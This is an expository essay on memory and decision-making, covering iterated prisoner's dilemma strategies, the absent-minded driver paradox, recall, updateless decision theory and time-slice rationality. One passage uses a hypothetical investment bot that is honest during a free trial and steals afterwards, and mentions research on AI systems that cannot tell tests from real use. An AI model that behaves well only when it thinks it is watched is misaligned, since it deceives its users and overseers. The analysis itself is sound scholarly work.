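In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) worked out how forgiving a player can be without inviting defection. They studied strategies that respond to the other player's last n moves, mostly in a version of the game where a player who cooperates loses c and the other player gains b. They looked for "partner" strategies, which never defect first and against which the other player can do no better than cooperate fully.

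An extension of Press and Dyson's argument shows that if a player responds only to the opponent's last n moves, the opponent has a best reply that depends only on those same moves and never randomises. So we don't have to check every possible opponent, which would be impossible. For n = 2, there are 16 such replies, and checking two of them is enough: always defecting, and alternating between cooperation and defection.

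Over two rounds, an alternating opponent loses c once and has a chance of receiving b in each round. That chance depends on whether its last two moves were "cooperated, then defected" or "defected, then cooperated". Full cooperation would earn it 2(b − c), so alternating earns no more than that only if the two probabilities average at most 1 − c/(2b). After two defections, the limit is 1 − c/b. If c is 1 and b is 2, a partner can cooperate up to 75 per cent of the time on average after one defection in the last two rounds, and up to 50 per cent after two. Tit-for-two-tats exceeds the first limit because it always cooperates after a single defection.

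For strategies that only count defections, the rule extends to any n. Each defection in the last n rounds must lower the probability of cooperating by at least c/(nb). Such a player still has to remember the order of those moves to know whether the move about to drop out of the window was a defection. The agent that had to report the tenth reading back faced the same problem.

Glynatsi and colleagues also simulated populations in which players copy successful strategies and new strategies appear at random. Cooperation was high only when partner strategies evolved, and it increased as n went from 1 to 3. The increase was much smaller when players could only count defections, so the order of moves was useful as well as the number of defections. The strategies that evolved typically punished a defection more if it happened in the last round than in the round before, although the formula for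 partners treats the two alike.

*Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) likewise concludes that long-memory strategies promote cooperation better than short-memory ones. This is compatible with Press and Dyson's theorem, which is about average payoffs against one fixed opponent, not about which strategies will spread. However, a longer window may not be the best way to add memory. *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* (2025) proposes a simpler alternative called CORE, which promoted cooperation more than limited-memory strategies did in the paper's simulations.

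### What people remember

Memory-one models describe much of human play. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had people state their strategies and found that most chose always defect, tit-for-tat or grim. If players make no mistakes, all three strategies need at most one round of memory. Backhaus and Breitmoser (2022), in *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, reanalysed 12 experiments and found strong evidence that people choose probabilistically instead of following fixed rules.

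*Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, by Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder, reports the largest test, which covers 232,298 choices by 2,612 people. Its model assumes that after the first round of a match, everyone uses the same memory-one strategy, meaning one that depends only on the previous round's moves. People usually keep cooperating after mutual cooperation and keep defecting after mutual defection, and they cooperate about a third of the time if the last moves differed. The model has only six parameters, but it predicted average cooperation in new sessions at least as well as more complicated methods.

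This is good evidence that one round is enough to predict averages, but weaker evidence that people forget earlier rounds. Averaging can hide a longer memory, as it did for tit-for-two-tats. The last moves differed in only about 14 per cent of the observations, which left few chances to see how earlier rounds affect people's interpretation of a defection. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder say that actual behaviour is much more complicated than their model.

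Their model also has a longer memory than its memory-one part alone. Each simulated player carries a number from one match to the next, which sets the chance of cooperating in the first round with a new partner. After each match, the number changes in proportion to the player's total payoff, rising if the player opened with cooperation and falling if the player opened with defection. This running total is an internal state, and it can make players with identical learning rules behave very differently after meeting different partners. For some versions of the game, the model's predictions after 10,000 matches still range from 0 to 79 per cent cooperation.

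People seem to use more of the past when mistakes are possible. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder cite a 2012 experiment in which players relied on longer memories when noise sometimes changed their moves. Earlier rounds then help a player judge whether a defection was deliberate. In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, researchers controlled how many past rounds players could use. Cooperation rose sharply when players could use any history and was highest with two rounds.

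Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring strategies from observations in long iterated Prisoner's dilemma experiments*, had people play 100 rounds, either with one partner or with a new one each time. They found that experiments of fewer than 25 rounds mostly record people learning the game. They fitted only memory-one strategies, partly because the screen showed players only the last round, and partly because Press and Dyson's theorem seemed to make longer memories hard to detect. The first reason is sensible, but the second doesn't follow. Equal average payoffs would hide a longer memory from someone who saw only the scores, but these researchers had every move, so they could have compared a player's choices when the last round was the same and earlier rounds differed.

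## A forgetful driver and agents who choose a whole policy

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a driver in a bar planning a trip home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and driving past both leads to a motel (payoff 1). The junctions look alike, and a driver who reaches one can't remember whether there has already been another. The driver therefore knows less about the past than a player who remembers only the last round of a prisoner's dilemma.

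One bit of memory would be enough to get home every time and earn 4. Piccione and Rubinstein rule out external aids, so the driver can't make a chalk mark on the dashboard. Both junctions therefore provide the same input, and a reactive mapping consists of a single number p, the probability of continuing. The driver gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p², so the average payoff is

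4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

Always exiting earns 0, never exiting earns 1, and tossing a fair coin at each junction earns 1.25 on average. The best choice is to continue with probability p = 2/3, which earns 4/3 on average.

### Why the plan looks wrong at a junction

Suppose the driver adopts this plan and reaches a junction. On such trips, the driver reaches the second junction two-thirds as often as the first, so the probability of being at the first is 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. Now the driver considers continuing with some other probability q from here on. This is worth 4q − 3q² at the first junction and q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 3q at the second, so the average is

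0.6(4q − 3q²) + 0.4(4 − 3q).

Keeping to the plan gives 1.6, but q = 1/3 gives 1.8. The driver now wants to exit twice as often as planned, although the payoffs have not changed and the driver always knew the trip would include a junction.

Piccione and Rubinstein see this as a conflict between two principles. One is to stick to the best plan unless one's information or preferences change, and the other is to maximise the expected payoff at every moment, given one's beliefs. The conflict is starker if the driver can't randomise. The best plan is then never to exit, which earns 1. At a junction, the driver thinks there is an even chance of being at the second, so exiting seems to be worth 2. But a driver who would exit now would also have exited at any earlier junction, so this must be the first, where it is better to continue.

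The figure of 1.8 is misleading because the calculation changes the driver's rule but keeps the chance of being at the second junction fixed at 0.4, even though that chance depends on the rule. A driver who switched to q = 1/3 at every junction would reach the second one only a third of the time and would earn an average of 1. Piccione and Rubinstein note that decision theory normally requires the possible states of the world to be independent of the agent's choice, and whether the driver is at the second junction depends on that choice.

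One could instead adjust the rule and the belief until they are consistent with each other, which happens when the driver exits with probability 5/9. The driver then no longer wants to change the rule, but earns 1.19 on average, less than under the original plan.

### How much of the trip the driver controls

Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, argue that there is no inconsistency. On their view, a driver at one junction can choose only the action there, and should take the probability of continuing at the other junction as given. If that probability is 2/3, exiting now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 at the first junction and 1 at the second, so its expected value is also 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. The driver therefore has no reason to abandon the plan.

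Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, survey this and other replies. Gilboa treats the driver as two agents, each equally likely to act first and each taking the other's behaviour as given. Halpern assumes that a driver who reconsiders the plan does so at the first junction. Under both approaches, the driver should exit a third of the time. However, Gilboa's version also has a solution in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Its average payoff is 2, which a driver who can't tell the junctions apart cannot achieve. Piccione and Rubinstein question Halpern's assumption, asking why a driver who reviews the plan and decides to keep it should rule out being at the second junction.

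They also ask Aumann and colleagues why a driver should regard a change of mind as a single event, with no bearing on what the same driver will do in identical circumstances. They find both this assumption and its opposite somewhat appealing, and say they have no firm view on how to resolve the paradox. But they call commitment to the original plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior".

Aumann and colleagues' argument is a good reason not to abandon the best plan. It does not always identify that plan, because inferior plans can also pass the same test. Aumann and colleagues accept that the driver can coordinate the two choices only at the planning stage.

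### Counting junctions or counting trips

The probability of 0.6 is the share of first junctions among all the junctions the driver reaches over many trips. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) calls this rule generalized thirding and compares it with generalized double halving, which divides the probability of each complete trip equally among the junctions on that trip. A third of trips end at the first exit and two-thirds include both junctions, so double halving gives the first junction a probability of 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3.

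The names come from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers wake a sleeper once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing the memory of the first waking. Thirders say that the sleeper, on waking, should assign heads a probability of one-third, and halfers say one-half.

Schwarz (2008) argues in *The Absentminded Driver* that the paradox disappears for halfers. Every trip includes at least one junction, so for a halfer, reaching one doesn't change the probability of any complete trip. If the driver evaluates each p with the beliefs that go with it, the expected payoff at a junction is again 4p − 3p². But halfer beliefs alone don't remove the paradox, because a halfer who kept the belief of 2/3 fixed while considering other rules would want to continue only five-twelfths of the time.

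Bets are one way to test the beliefs. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) imagine a passenger in a car that exits with probability 1/2 at each junction. At the start, the chance of passing both exits is 1/4. At a junction, a thirder puts it at 1/3, despite having learned nothing new. Suppose a ticket costs $30 and pays $100 if the car passes both exits. On average, buying one ticket at the start loses $5 per trip, but a policy of buying one at every junction gains $5, because the passenger holds two winning tickets whenever the car passes both exits.

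Piccione and Rubinstein describe a bet on which halfers can lose money. A player passes through either one decision point or two that look alike, with equal probability. At each point, the player can accept a bet that gains $1.10 if there is only one point and loses $1 if there are two. A halfer who considers each bet separately always accepts, and loses an average of 45 cents. The halfer can avoid this loss by treating acceptance as a policy that loses $2 whenever there are two decision points.

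Thirder beliefs therefore give the right price for a bet that the driver can make at every junction. But the driver receives the payoff from the trip home only once, however many junctions it includes, so the same beliefs can mislead a driver who uses them to choose p for the whole trip.

### Kuhn's theorem

The driver could draw a complete plan at random in the bar and follow it, which game theorists call a mixed strategy, or randomise separately at each junction, which they call a behavioural strategy. A player has perfect recall if they never forget past information or actions. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that, for such a player, every strategy of either type has a counterpart of the other type that produces the same probabilities of outcomes.

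A player can convert a behavioural strategy into a mixed one by making all the random choices in advance, one for each situation that might arise, and writing down the results. To convert a mixed strategy into a behavioural one, the player chooses each action with its probability under the mixed strategy, conditional on what the player has already seen and done. Suppose the mixed strategy is to go left twice with probability 1/2 and right twice otherwise. Under the equivalent behavioural strategy, the player tosses a coin to choose the first turn and then repeats that turn.

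Both conversions can fail when the agent forgets. The driver cannot tell the two junctions apart, so a plan made in the bar gives the same instruction for both. With a mixed strategy, the driver therefore never gets home and has an expected payoff of at most 1, compared with 4/3 for the best behavioural strategy.

For a player who forgets the first of two turns, the mixed strategy can be better than choosing separately at each turn. In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe a footballer taking a penalty who picks a side before the whistle and again just before kicking, having forgotten the first choice. The shot can succeed only if the choices match. Tossing a coin each time makes them match only half the time, while always picking the same side lets the goalkeeper dive that way. A mixed strategy avoids both problems by drawing at random between "left twice"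 and "right twice", but the footballer would have to remember which plan had been drawn.

Absentmindedness means forgetting whether one has been in the same situation before. The footballer has forgotten the earlier choice but knows that the whistle has blown, so isn't absentminded. Piccione and Rubinstein credit John Isbell with proving that, for a single decision-maker, randomising at each choice can beat every fixed plan only if the decision-maker is absentminded. The reactive agents that listened for the tiger were absentminded, which is why tossing coins could help them.

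### What a memory is worth

Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, measure the value of recall as a player's payoff with perfect recall divided by the payoff without it. For the driver, this is 4 ÷ 4/3 = 3. Perfect recall restores only what the player once knew. In one of their examples, a forgetful player earns 2/3, a player who remembers everything earns 3/2, and one who can also see the outcome of a hidden chance event earns 2. The value of recall there is 3/2 ÷ 2/3 = 9/4, which excludes the gain from 3/2 to 2 because that gain comes from new information.

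The ratio has no general upper limit. Suppose a player must choose left five times and then right five times, but forgets everything after each choice. A player with recall would always succeed, but this player can do no better than toss a coin each time, which succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts.

Berker and colleagues attribute the value of recall to absentmindedness and chance when a single player acts optimally. If a problem has neither, the value is 1, because the player can work out a whole course of action in advance. If there is absentmindedness but no chance, they put an upper limit on the value by working out how often a forgetful player could reach each outcome. The driver can get home a quarter of the time by tossing a coin, for an expected payoff of at least 1, so recall can multiply the payoff by at most 4. As an example with chance, suppose a player sees one of n equally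 likely colours and must name it twice. A player who has forgotten the colour by the second time succeeds with probability 1/n, so recall multiplies the expected payoff by n.

With more than one player, recall can hurt everyone. In another of their examples, Alice is considering an investment bot named Bobble, which offers a free trial. If Bobble cheats during the trial, Alice finds out and leaves, but if it cheats afterwards, it can take her money. A bot that can't tell whether the trial is over does best by behaving honestly throughout, so Alice can trust it. A bot that remembers will behave honestly during the trial and then steal. Alice can predict this, so she refuses to deal with it. The harm comes from Alice knowing that Bobble remembers, since a bot with a secret memory could still rob her.

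### Finding the best forgetful policy

The driver's payoff, 4p − 3p², is a polynomial in p, the probability of continuing. In any problem of this kind, the expected payoff is a polynomial in the probabilities that make up the policy, so finding the best policy means maximizing that polynomial. This is NP-hard in general, and so is calculating the value of recall.

Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, use the fact that a square can't be negative. For the driver,

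4/3 − (4p − 3p²) = 3(p − 2/3)².

The right-hand side is never below zero, so the payoff cannot exceed 4/3 for any value of p. Their method searches for proofs of this form, allowing more complicated expressions at each level, and the upper bounds it finds converge on the best possible payoff. If a single player is forgetful but not absentminded, the method reaches the exact answer at a finite level that depends on how many situations the player can distinguish, though higher levels need larger calculations.

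*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) aims for something easier, a policy that the player can't improve on by departing from it once and following it everywhere else. If the driver continues half the time, continuing once at the first junction scores 2.5. The driver reaches the second junction on half of trips, and continuing there earns 1, which adds 0.5 for a total of 3. Exiting once scores 0 at the first junction and 0.5 × 4 = 2 at the second, for a total of 2. The driver should therefore continue more often, until both actions score the same at p = 2/3.

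They tested this approach on 61 problems, some about AI systems that must forget private information or that can't tell a simulated test from real use. A commercial program that searches for the best possible policy failed on all but tiny problems. Regret matching keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than the current policy, and favours the actions with the highest positive totals. It usually found a stable policy much faster than gradient descent, the standard method, which takes small uphill steps, and the result was at least as good. This is strong evidence that forgetful policies can be computed on a useful scale, although a policy that no single change improves may still be far from the best.

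### Updateless decision theory

Under Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent should follow the policy (a complete mapping from inputs to outputs) that it would have judged best before receiving any observations. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Dai applies UDT by writing the trip as a short program that calls the same decision function at both junctions. Each call gives the function a random string of symbols, which it can use to randomize its choice. The best function returns "exit" for a third of the possible strings, which matches the plan the driver made in the bar.

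In UDT, the two junctions are two places where one function is evaluated, so the driver doesn't need to estimate the probability of being at the first. Wei Dai asks why Aumann and colleagues introduced a more complicated test when the driver could remember or recompute the plan at each junction, and notes that they never argued against doing so. In the comments on the post, Wei Dai says that UDT makes the right decision but is not very satisfying as an account of what the driver should believe, because it doesn't use the probability of being at the first junction. The passenger's bets suggest that this probability has a use, even if the driver doesn't need it to choose p.

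Wei Dai's first version of UDT chose one output at a time. When the agent received an input, it worked out what each possible output would imply about its other instances, then gave the output with the best overall consequences. Wei Dai later found a problem that this version could not solve. Someone copies an agent and gives the copies the numbers 1 and 2. Each copy must choose A or B without communicating with the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing otherwise.

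Copy 1 might reason that copy 2 will make the same choice it does, in which case A and B both appear to be worth nothing. Alternatively, it might assume that copy 2 will do the opposite, in which case both appear to be worth $10. It then has no reason to prefer either and might as well choose A. But copy 2 runs the same program and reasons the same way, so it also chooses A, and both get nothing.

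The revised version, UDT 1.1, sets its own number aside and compares complete mappings:

| Mapping | Output for 1 | Output for 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | A | A | $0 |
| second | B | B | $0 |
| third | A | B | $10 |
| fourth | B | A | $10 |

Both copies run the same program, so they consider the mappings in the same order and take the first of the two that win. Each then looks up its own number in that mapping, so copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B. If copy 2 had picked the fourth mapping instead, both would have chosen A.

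One could defend the original version by giving the agent certain beliefs at the start, for example that number 1 always chooses A. The agent would then succeed, but only because its designer had already solved the coordination problem and put the answer into those beliefs.

An agent that chooses each output separately can also settle on an inferior policy. Suppose an agent sees a coin toss and then asks for either $10 or $20. It gets that amount only if it would have asked for the same amount had the coin landed the other way, and otherwise gets nothing. If it expects to ask for $10 after heads, its best output after tails is also $10, and vice versa. By comparing whole mappings, the agent can see that asking for $20 in both cases is better. Piccione and Rubinstein give a similar example of a forgetful player who can't improve an inferior plan by changing either of two actions alone.

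But choosing a whole mapping doesn't restore lost memory. If the junctions had numbers, as the copies do, the best mapping would be to continue at 1 and exit at 2, which earns 4. Because the junctions look the same, every mapping has to treat them alike, so a driver who uses UDT still earns only 4/3.

### Agents that face predictors

*absent minded driver dilemma* points out that the driver's two choices are related only because of his poor memory. In other problems, choices are related because someone predicts what the agent would do. In counterfactual mugging, a standard example, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after tails. A policy of paying is worth (100 − 10)/2 = $45 on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing.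 An agent that follows UDT therefore pays, even after seeing the coin land tails.

UDT sometimes favours refusing to pay. Suppose a house has a 1 per cent chance of termites, which would cost $10,000 to remove. A reliable predictor sends the owner a letter if exactly one of these is true: the house has termites, or the owner would respond to the letter by sending $100. An owner who would pay receives the letter whenever there are no termites, and so loses 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 10,000 = $199 on average. An owner who would refuse receives it only when there are termites, and loses $100 on average. Once the letter arrives, paying would be good evidence that the house has no termites, but it would not remove any. The owner should therefore adopt a policy of refusing.

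### The cost of choosing everything in advance

The number of mappings grows extremely quickly. If an agent receives one bit at a time and chooses between two actions after each history of fewer than ten bits, it has 1,023 possible histories and 2¹⁰²³, or about 10³⁰⁸, deterministic policies. If the inputs can be any real number, there are infinitely many policies. An infinite set of policies may have no best one. For example, if waiting a day longer always earns slightly more but waiting forever earns nothing, every policy has a better alternative.

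An agent doesn't have to list all the mappings to choose a good one. The sum-of-squares method proves that a policy is best without trying the others, and regret matching improves a policy by small changes. But small changes bring back some of the difficulty that UDT 1.1 was meant to solve. If each numbered copy chooses A with probability 1/2, they average $5, and changing the probability for only one of them makes no difference. A search that considers one input at a time can therefore stop there. No method can be fast in every case, because a predictor could reward one mapping out of 10³⁰⁸ and punish the rest. Practical versions of UDT will need to assume that they won't face such a predictor, or to learn which kinds of predictor the world contains.

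Logical learning raises a different difficulty, because an agent must work out what each policy would lead to before it can compare them at the start, and this takes time. One reply is that a policy can include instructions to calculate, so the agent doesn't need to know every answer in advance. This doesn't help when a calculation replaces the coin. Suppose the predictor in the mugging example uses a distant digit of pi, with "odd" in place of tails. An agent that chooses its policy before calculating the digit will agree to pay, but one that first finds that the digit is odd will see nothing to gain by paying. UDT doesn't specify how much mathematics an agent should do before choosing its policy, so its advice in such cases is incomplete.

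UDT agents choose a policy that maps observations to actions, and the policy can respond to those observations in any way. Critics who also object that UDT asks agents to ignore what they have learned are therefore only partly right. When there are no copies or predictors and the agent has perfect recall, the best policy chosen in advance also gives the best action at every later point. An agent listening for the tiger can choose its whole policy before the first growl or update its belief after each one, and both methods lead to the same actions.

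The objection does apply to the mugging. An agent that has seen tails knows it will never receive the $100, yet under UDT it should hand over $10 because of what would have happened after heads. A defender can reply that agents who pay are richer on average, and that an agent expecting such offers would want to commit itself to paying. This is a strong argument for building or becoming an agent that pays, but a weaker reason to pay for someone who has made no commitment and cares only about what happens from now on. The objection doesn't apply to the driver, because the plan made in the bar and the choices made at the junctions all serve the same trip.

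## Plans and altered memories: whether reasons bind a person or a moment

The forgetful driver made a plan in a bar and then had to decide at a junction whether to keep to it. People with ordinary memories face a similar question whenever they decide on Monday what to do on Friday. Philosophers disagree about whether Monday's decision should affect what the person does on Friday, beyond the reasons they have on Friday anyway. Some think a person can be rational or irrational in how their thoughts and actions fit together over time, while others think rationality concerns only a person at a single moment, called a time-slice.

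### Fickle Frank

In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden imagines a physicist called Frank who favours one interpretation of quantum mechanics at breakfast, another by mid-morning and a third at lunch, without learning anything new. Frank seems irrational, yet a conference in Frankfurt full of physicists who hold these same views seems respectable. Hedden attributes the difference to evidence. The physicists may have different evidence, while Frank has the same evidence all day. Hedden thinks two physicists with exactly the same evidence ought to agree too, so the contrast doesn't show that people must agree with their past selves in a way that they needn't agree with each other.

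Hedden's view, time-slice rationality, combines two claims. The first, synchronicity, is that the attitudes you ought to have at a time do not depend directly on your attitudes at other times. The second, impartiality, is that your beliefs about your own past and future attitudes should influence you in the same way as your beliefs about other people's. For example, if you trust the opinion you held last week because you had just read the relevant report, you should put as much trust in the opinion of a colleague who had just read it.

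The article is about belief, but Hedden's 2015 book, *Reasons without Persons*, extends the view to rationality in general. Lenman, in *Reasons without Humans*, quotes the book's blunter version of Synchronicity: "All requirements of rationality are synchronic." In *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action under Indeterminacy*, Sarah Moss defends a similar position, that the only fundamental facts about rationality are facts about what is rational at each moment.

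Synchronicity resembles the Markov property because, given the present mental state, the past adds nothing to what the person ought to believe. This doesn't turn the person into a reactive mapping, since a present mental state can include memories. Someone who remembers every growl from behind the tiger's doors can use them all. Past experiences and decisions matter only through their effects on the present mental state.

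The comparison fails in other respects. The Markov property is about prediction, whereas Synchronicity is about what someone ought to think. A Markov state must also include everything that affects what comes next, such as a habit or a low blood-sugar level, while Hedden's includes only mental states. Hedden also allows those mental states to be defined partly by the person's history. On some theories, whether a thought is about water depends on whether the thinker's past dealings were with water or with a different liquid that looks the same. Two people with physically identical brains could then be in different mental states because their pasts differed.

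### Two roads to Shangri-La

The philosopher Frank Arntzenius invented a case on which the two sides disagree. The guardians of Shangri-La toss a fair coin to decide which road a traveller takes. If it lands heads, the traveller goes by the mountains and remembers the journey for ever. If it lands tails, the traveller goes by the sea, but on arrival the guardians replace that memory with a false memory of the mountain journey. The traveller knows these rules from the start.

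Hedden uses the case against Conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule for changing credences (degrees of belief). When someone learns E, their new credence in any claim H should equal their old credence in H given E:

P₁(H) = P₀(H | E).

The agent listening for the tiger updated its beliefs in this way. For the traveller, the credence in having gone by the mountains would be:

| Road taken | Before the toss | On the road | On arrival, by Conditionalization | On arrival, according to Hedden |
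|---|---|---|---|---|
| mountains | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| sea | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

A traveller who arrives by the mountains learns nothing new about the route, so Conditionalization leaves their credence in having come that way at 1. Hedden argues that it should fall to 0.5, because the traveller would have the same apparent memory either way. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the mountains given that memory is (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5. Conditionalization gives an even stranger result for a traveller who arrives by the sea. Under Conditionalization, no new evidence can raise a credence of 0, so this traveller should remain certain of having come by the sea despite vividly remembering the mountains.

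Hedden's replacement starts from a single rational prior, P, which gives the plausibility of every claim before any evidence. At each moment, a person's credence in H should be P(H | E), where E is all the evidence they have then. If the person never loses evidence, this gives the same results as Conditionalization, since updating on one piece of evidence and then another is the same as updating on both at once. Cassell (2025), in *Time-slice epistemology for Bayesians*, describes this as a general strategy among sceptics about norms over time, who offer rules for a single moment that, if followed at every moment, mimic the rules they reject.

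In the terms used for the thermostat, Conditionalization is a state model that keeps the latest belief and revises it. Hedden's rule recalculates the belief from whatever records remain. The two give different answers only if some records have been lost or changed.

One defence of Conditionalization is that it covers only learning, not forgetting. Hedden replies that it is then an incomplete theory of how beliefs should change, and that ordinary forgetting shows this. Someone who is certain of having had cereal this morning will not remember it in ten years, and should not still be certain then. Another defence is that a traveller who really saw the mountains still knows this, and so is in a different mental state from one with a false memory. Hedden answers that the belief is no longer knowledge, because it would have been false if the coin had landed the other way. *Person moments make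 sense of anthropics* denies that Arntzenius's cases require anyone to change beliefs other than by conditionalizing.

A credence of 0.5 in each route is hard to improve on as advice to someone standing in Shangri-La. A rule that requires certainty about the route actually taken is useless there, because travellers by either road would think they were following it by being certain they came through the mountains. The traveller who did come through the mountains has still lost something, having been correctly certain of the route and now having to guess. Hedden regards this loss as a misfortune and not a failure of reason.

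### Bets that guarantee a loss

The main argument for Conditionalization is that people who violate it will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose someone's credence in E is 0.5 and their credence in H given E is 0.75, but on learning E they would have a credence in H of only 0.65. A bookie offers two bets now and a third if E turns out to be true, adding a cent each time as an incentive:

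| Outcome | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E and H | +$25 | +$5 | −$35 | −$5 |
| E but not H | −$75 | +$5 | +$65 | −$5 |
| not E | 0 | −$5 | not offered | −$5 |

Each bet looks fair when the bookie offers it. For example, the third has an expected value of 0.35 × 65 − 0.65 × 35 = 0. With the extra cent, the person accepts every time and always loses about $5.

Hedden compares this to a prisoner's dilemma between the earlier self and the later self. Each does what seems best, and both end up worse off than if both had refused. Hedden says that two time-slices, like two prisoners, can reach a bad outcome without either being irrational. Anyone who insists that a person's time-slices differ from the prisoners in this respect assumes what the argument was meant to prove.

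This is a fair reply to the argument as a proof, but it is less satisfying for the person who has lost $5, because the earlier and later selves share a bank account, while the prisoners have separate interests. Hedden accepts that people care about their future selves but points out that this doesn't prevent the loss. The two selves want the same money and disagree only about which bets will earn it.

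### Pre, Lefty and Righty

Hedden's other main argument comes from puzzles about personal identity. A woman called Pre enters a teletransporter in New York, which scans her body, vaporizes it and creates two exact duplicates, Lefty in Los Angeles and Righty in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether Pre survives as Lefty, as Righty, as both or as neither. But if Lefty now learns something, we can work out what she should believe from her evidence alone. Conditionalization, though, ties her credences to Pre's only if they are the same person, so we would have to settle whether they are before we could apply it.

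One could repair the rule by replacing identity with psychological continuity, which connects Pre to both duplicates because information carries over to Lefty and Righty even if neither is the same person as Pre. Hedden objects that continuity comes in degrees and that nobody has explained how a degree of continuity would constrain a credence. It is also unclear why continuity should matter, since it is usually not evidence about the question at hand.

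Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, accepts for the sake of argument that an agent's mental state at each moment settles which beliefs are rational at that moment, but denies that this is all there is to rationality. An arrow does not move at any single instant, but Zeno was wrong to conclude that it never moves, because motion takes time. Reasoning takes time too, so Podgorski proposes that some norms apply to processes such as forming a belief.

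In one of Podgorski's examples, Minnie always breaks her promises, except those she makes on the thirteenth of the month. Today is the thirteenth, and she promises to come to a party. The host starts to form the belief that she will come, but forgets the date just as the belief is complete. The host's evidence at that moment suggests that she won't come. Podgorski thinks it was still rational to form the belief, because the host used all the evidence available while reasoning.

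A defender of time-slices can answer this by treating good reasoning as whatever tends to produce beliefs that fit the evidence at each moment. The host reasoned well in that sense and was unlucky. Podgorski's other example is harder to answer. Lightning strikes one woman halfway through an inference, and she forgets her evidence and stops. Elsewhere, lightning puts another woman's brain into the same halfway state, and she goes on to form the belief. Together, the two women go through exactly the momentary states of someone who makes the whole inference normally, yet neither has formed a belief in response to evidence. A list of states leaves out whether each one produced the next, which the update rule in a state model describes.

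Norms of this kind require a causal connection between states but not personal identity. Pre could start an inference and Lefty could finish it, whether or not they are the same person. Podgorski's proposal therefore avoids the argument from teletransportation. It doesn't rescue Conditionalization in its usual form, however, because a lucky series of lightning strikes could satisfy that rule as well.

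Podgorski also doubts that Hedden can explain what is wrong with Frank. Hedden's explanation relies on Uniqueness, the principle that any body of evidence makes only one set of beliefs rational. This principle is controversial because jurors who hear the same trial often seem to disagree reasonably. Hedden replies that jurors bring different background information and that someone can fall short of ideal rationality without being crazy. But Podgorski points out that the explanation also depends on what counts as evidence. If Frank's beliefs are part of his evidence, then his evidence changes every time he changes his mind. If only his present experiences count, he has too little evidence to support most of what anyone believes about physics.

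### A flight on Sunday and a ticket for the theatre

Hedden agrees that nothing like Uniqueness applies to preferences such as chocolate over vanilla. Plans raise the same difficulty, because there are often several reasonable things to do. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman asks why people form intentions for the future instead of deciding when the time comes. He answers that people have limited time to deliberate and need to coordinate with others and with themselves.

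Suppose someone intends to fly to San Francisco on Sunday evening. They now need to work out how to get to the airport. They could take the afternoon limousine, but they also plan to meet an old friend that afternoon. That leaves a taxi or a bus after the meeting, so they need to weigh speed against cost only for those two. Earlier intentions thus determine which questions come up and which answers are worth considering. Intentions can do this only if they last, so Bratman thinks people should not normally reconsider them.

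In another of Bratman's examples, someone who has decided to go to the theatre learns on the way that a string quartet is playing nearby. To use invented numbers, suppose the concert would be worth $10 more than the play, but rethinking the evening and rearranging plans with friends would take $15 worth of time and trouble. It is reasonable to go to the play, even though someone with no plans would reasonably choose the concert. People can't do this calculation every time, because calculating also takes time and trouble. They rely on habits, and Bratman judges a decision not to reconsider by whether the habits behind it serve the person well in the long run.

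A believer in time-slices can accept most of this. The intention to see the play is a present mental state, and the trouble of changing plans is a present reason to keep them. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) challenges the view more directly, arguing that there must be at least one norm over time, which is to fill in the details of partial plans. If the traveller never works out how to reach the airport, something has gone wrong, but on both Thursday and Friday there was still time to do it later.

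### A million dollars for an intention

The clearest test of whether intentions have authority of their own is a case where carrying out a plan brings no benefit when the time comes to act. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) describes a billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention at midnight, and if you have it, the money will be in your account by morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money.

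If a day of illness is as bad as losing $10,000, the possible outcomes are:

| At midnight | In the afternoon | Result |
|---|---|---|
| intend to drink | drink | $990,000 |
| intend to drink | do not drink | $1,000,000 |
| do not intend to drink | do not drink | $0 |

The middle row is the best outcome, but nobody can plan for it, because someone who plans to change their mind in the morning doesn't intend to drink. The contract also rules out hiring a hitman to enforce the plan, having a hypnotist implant the intention, or forgetting the relevant facts. Replacing your memory of the offer, as the guardians of Shangri-La might, would therefore break the contract.

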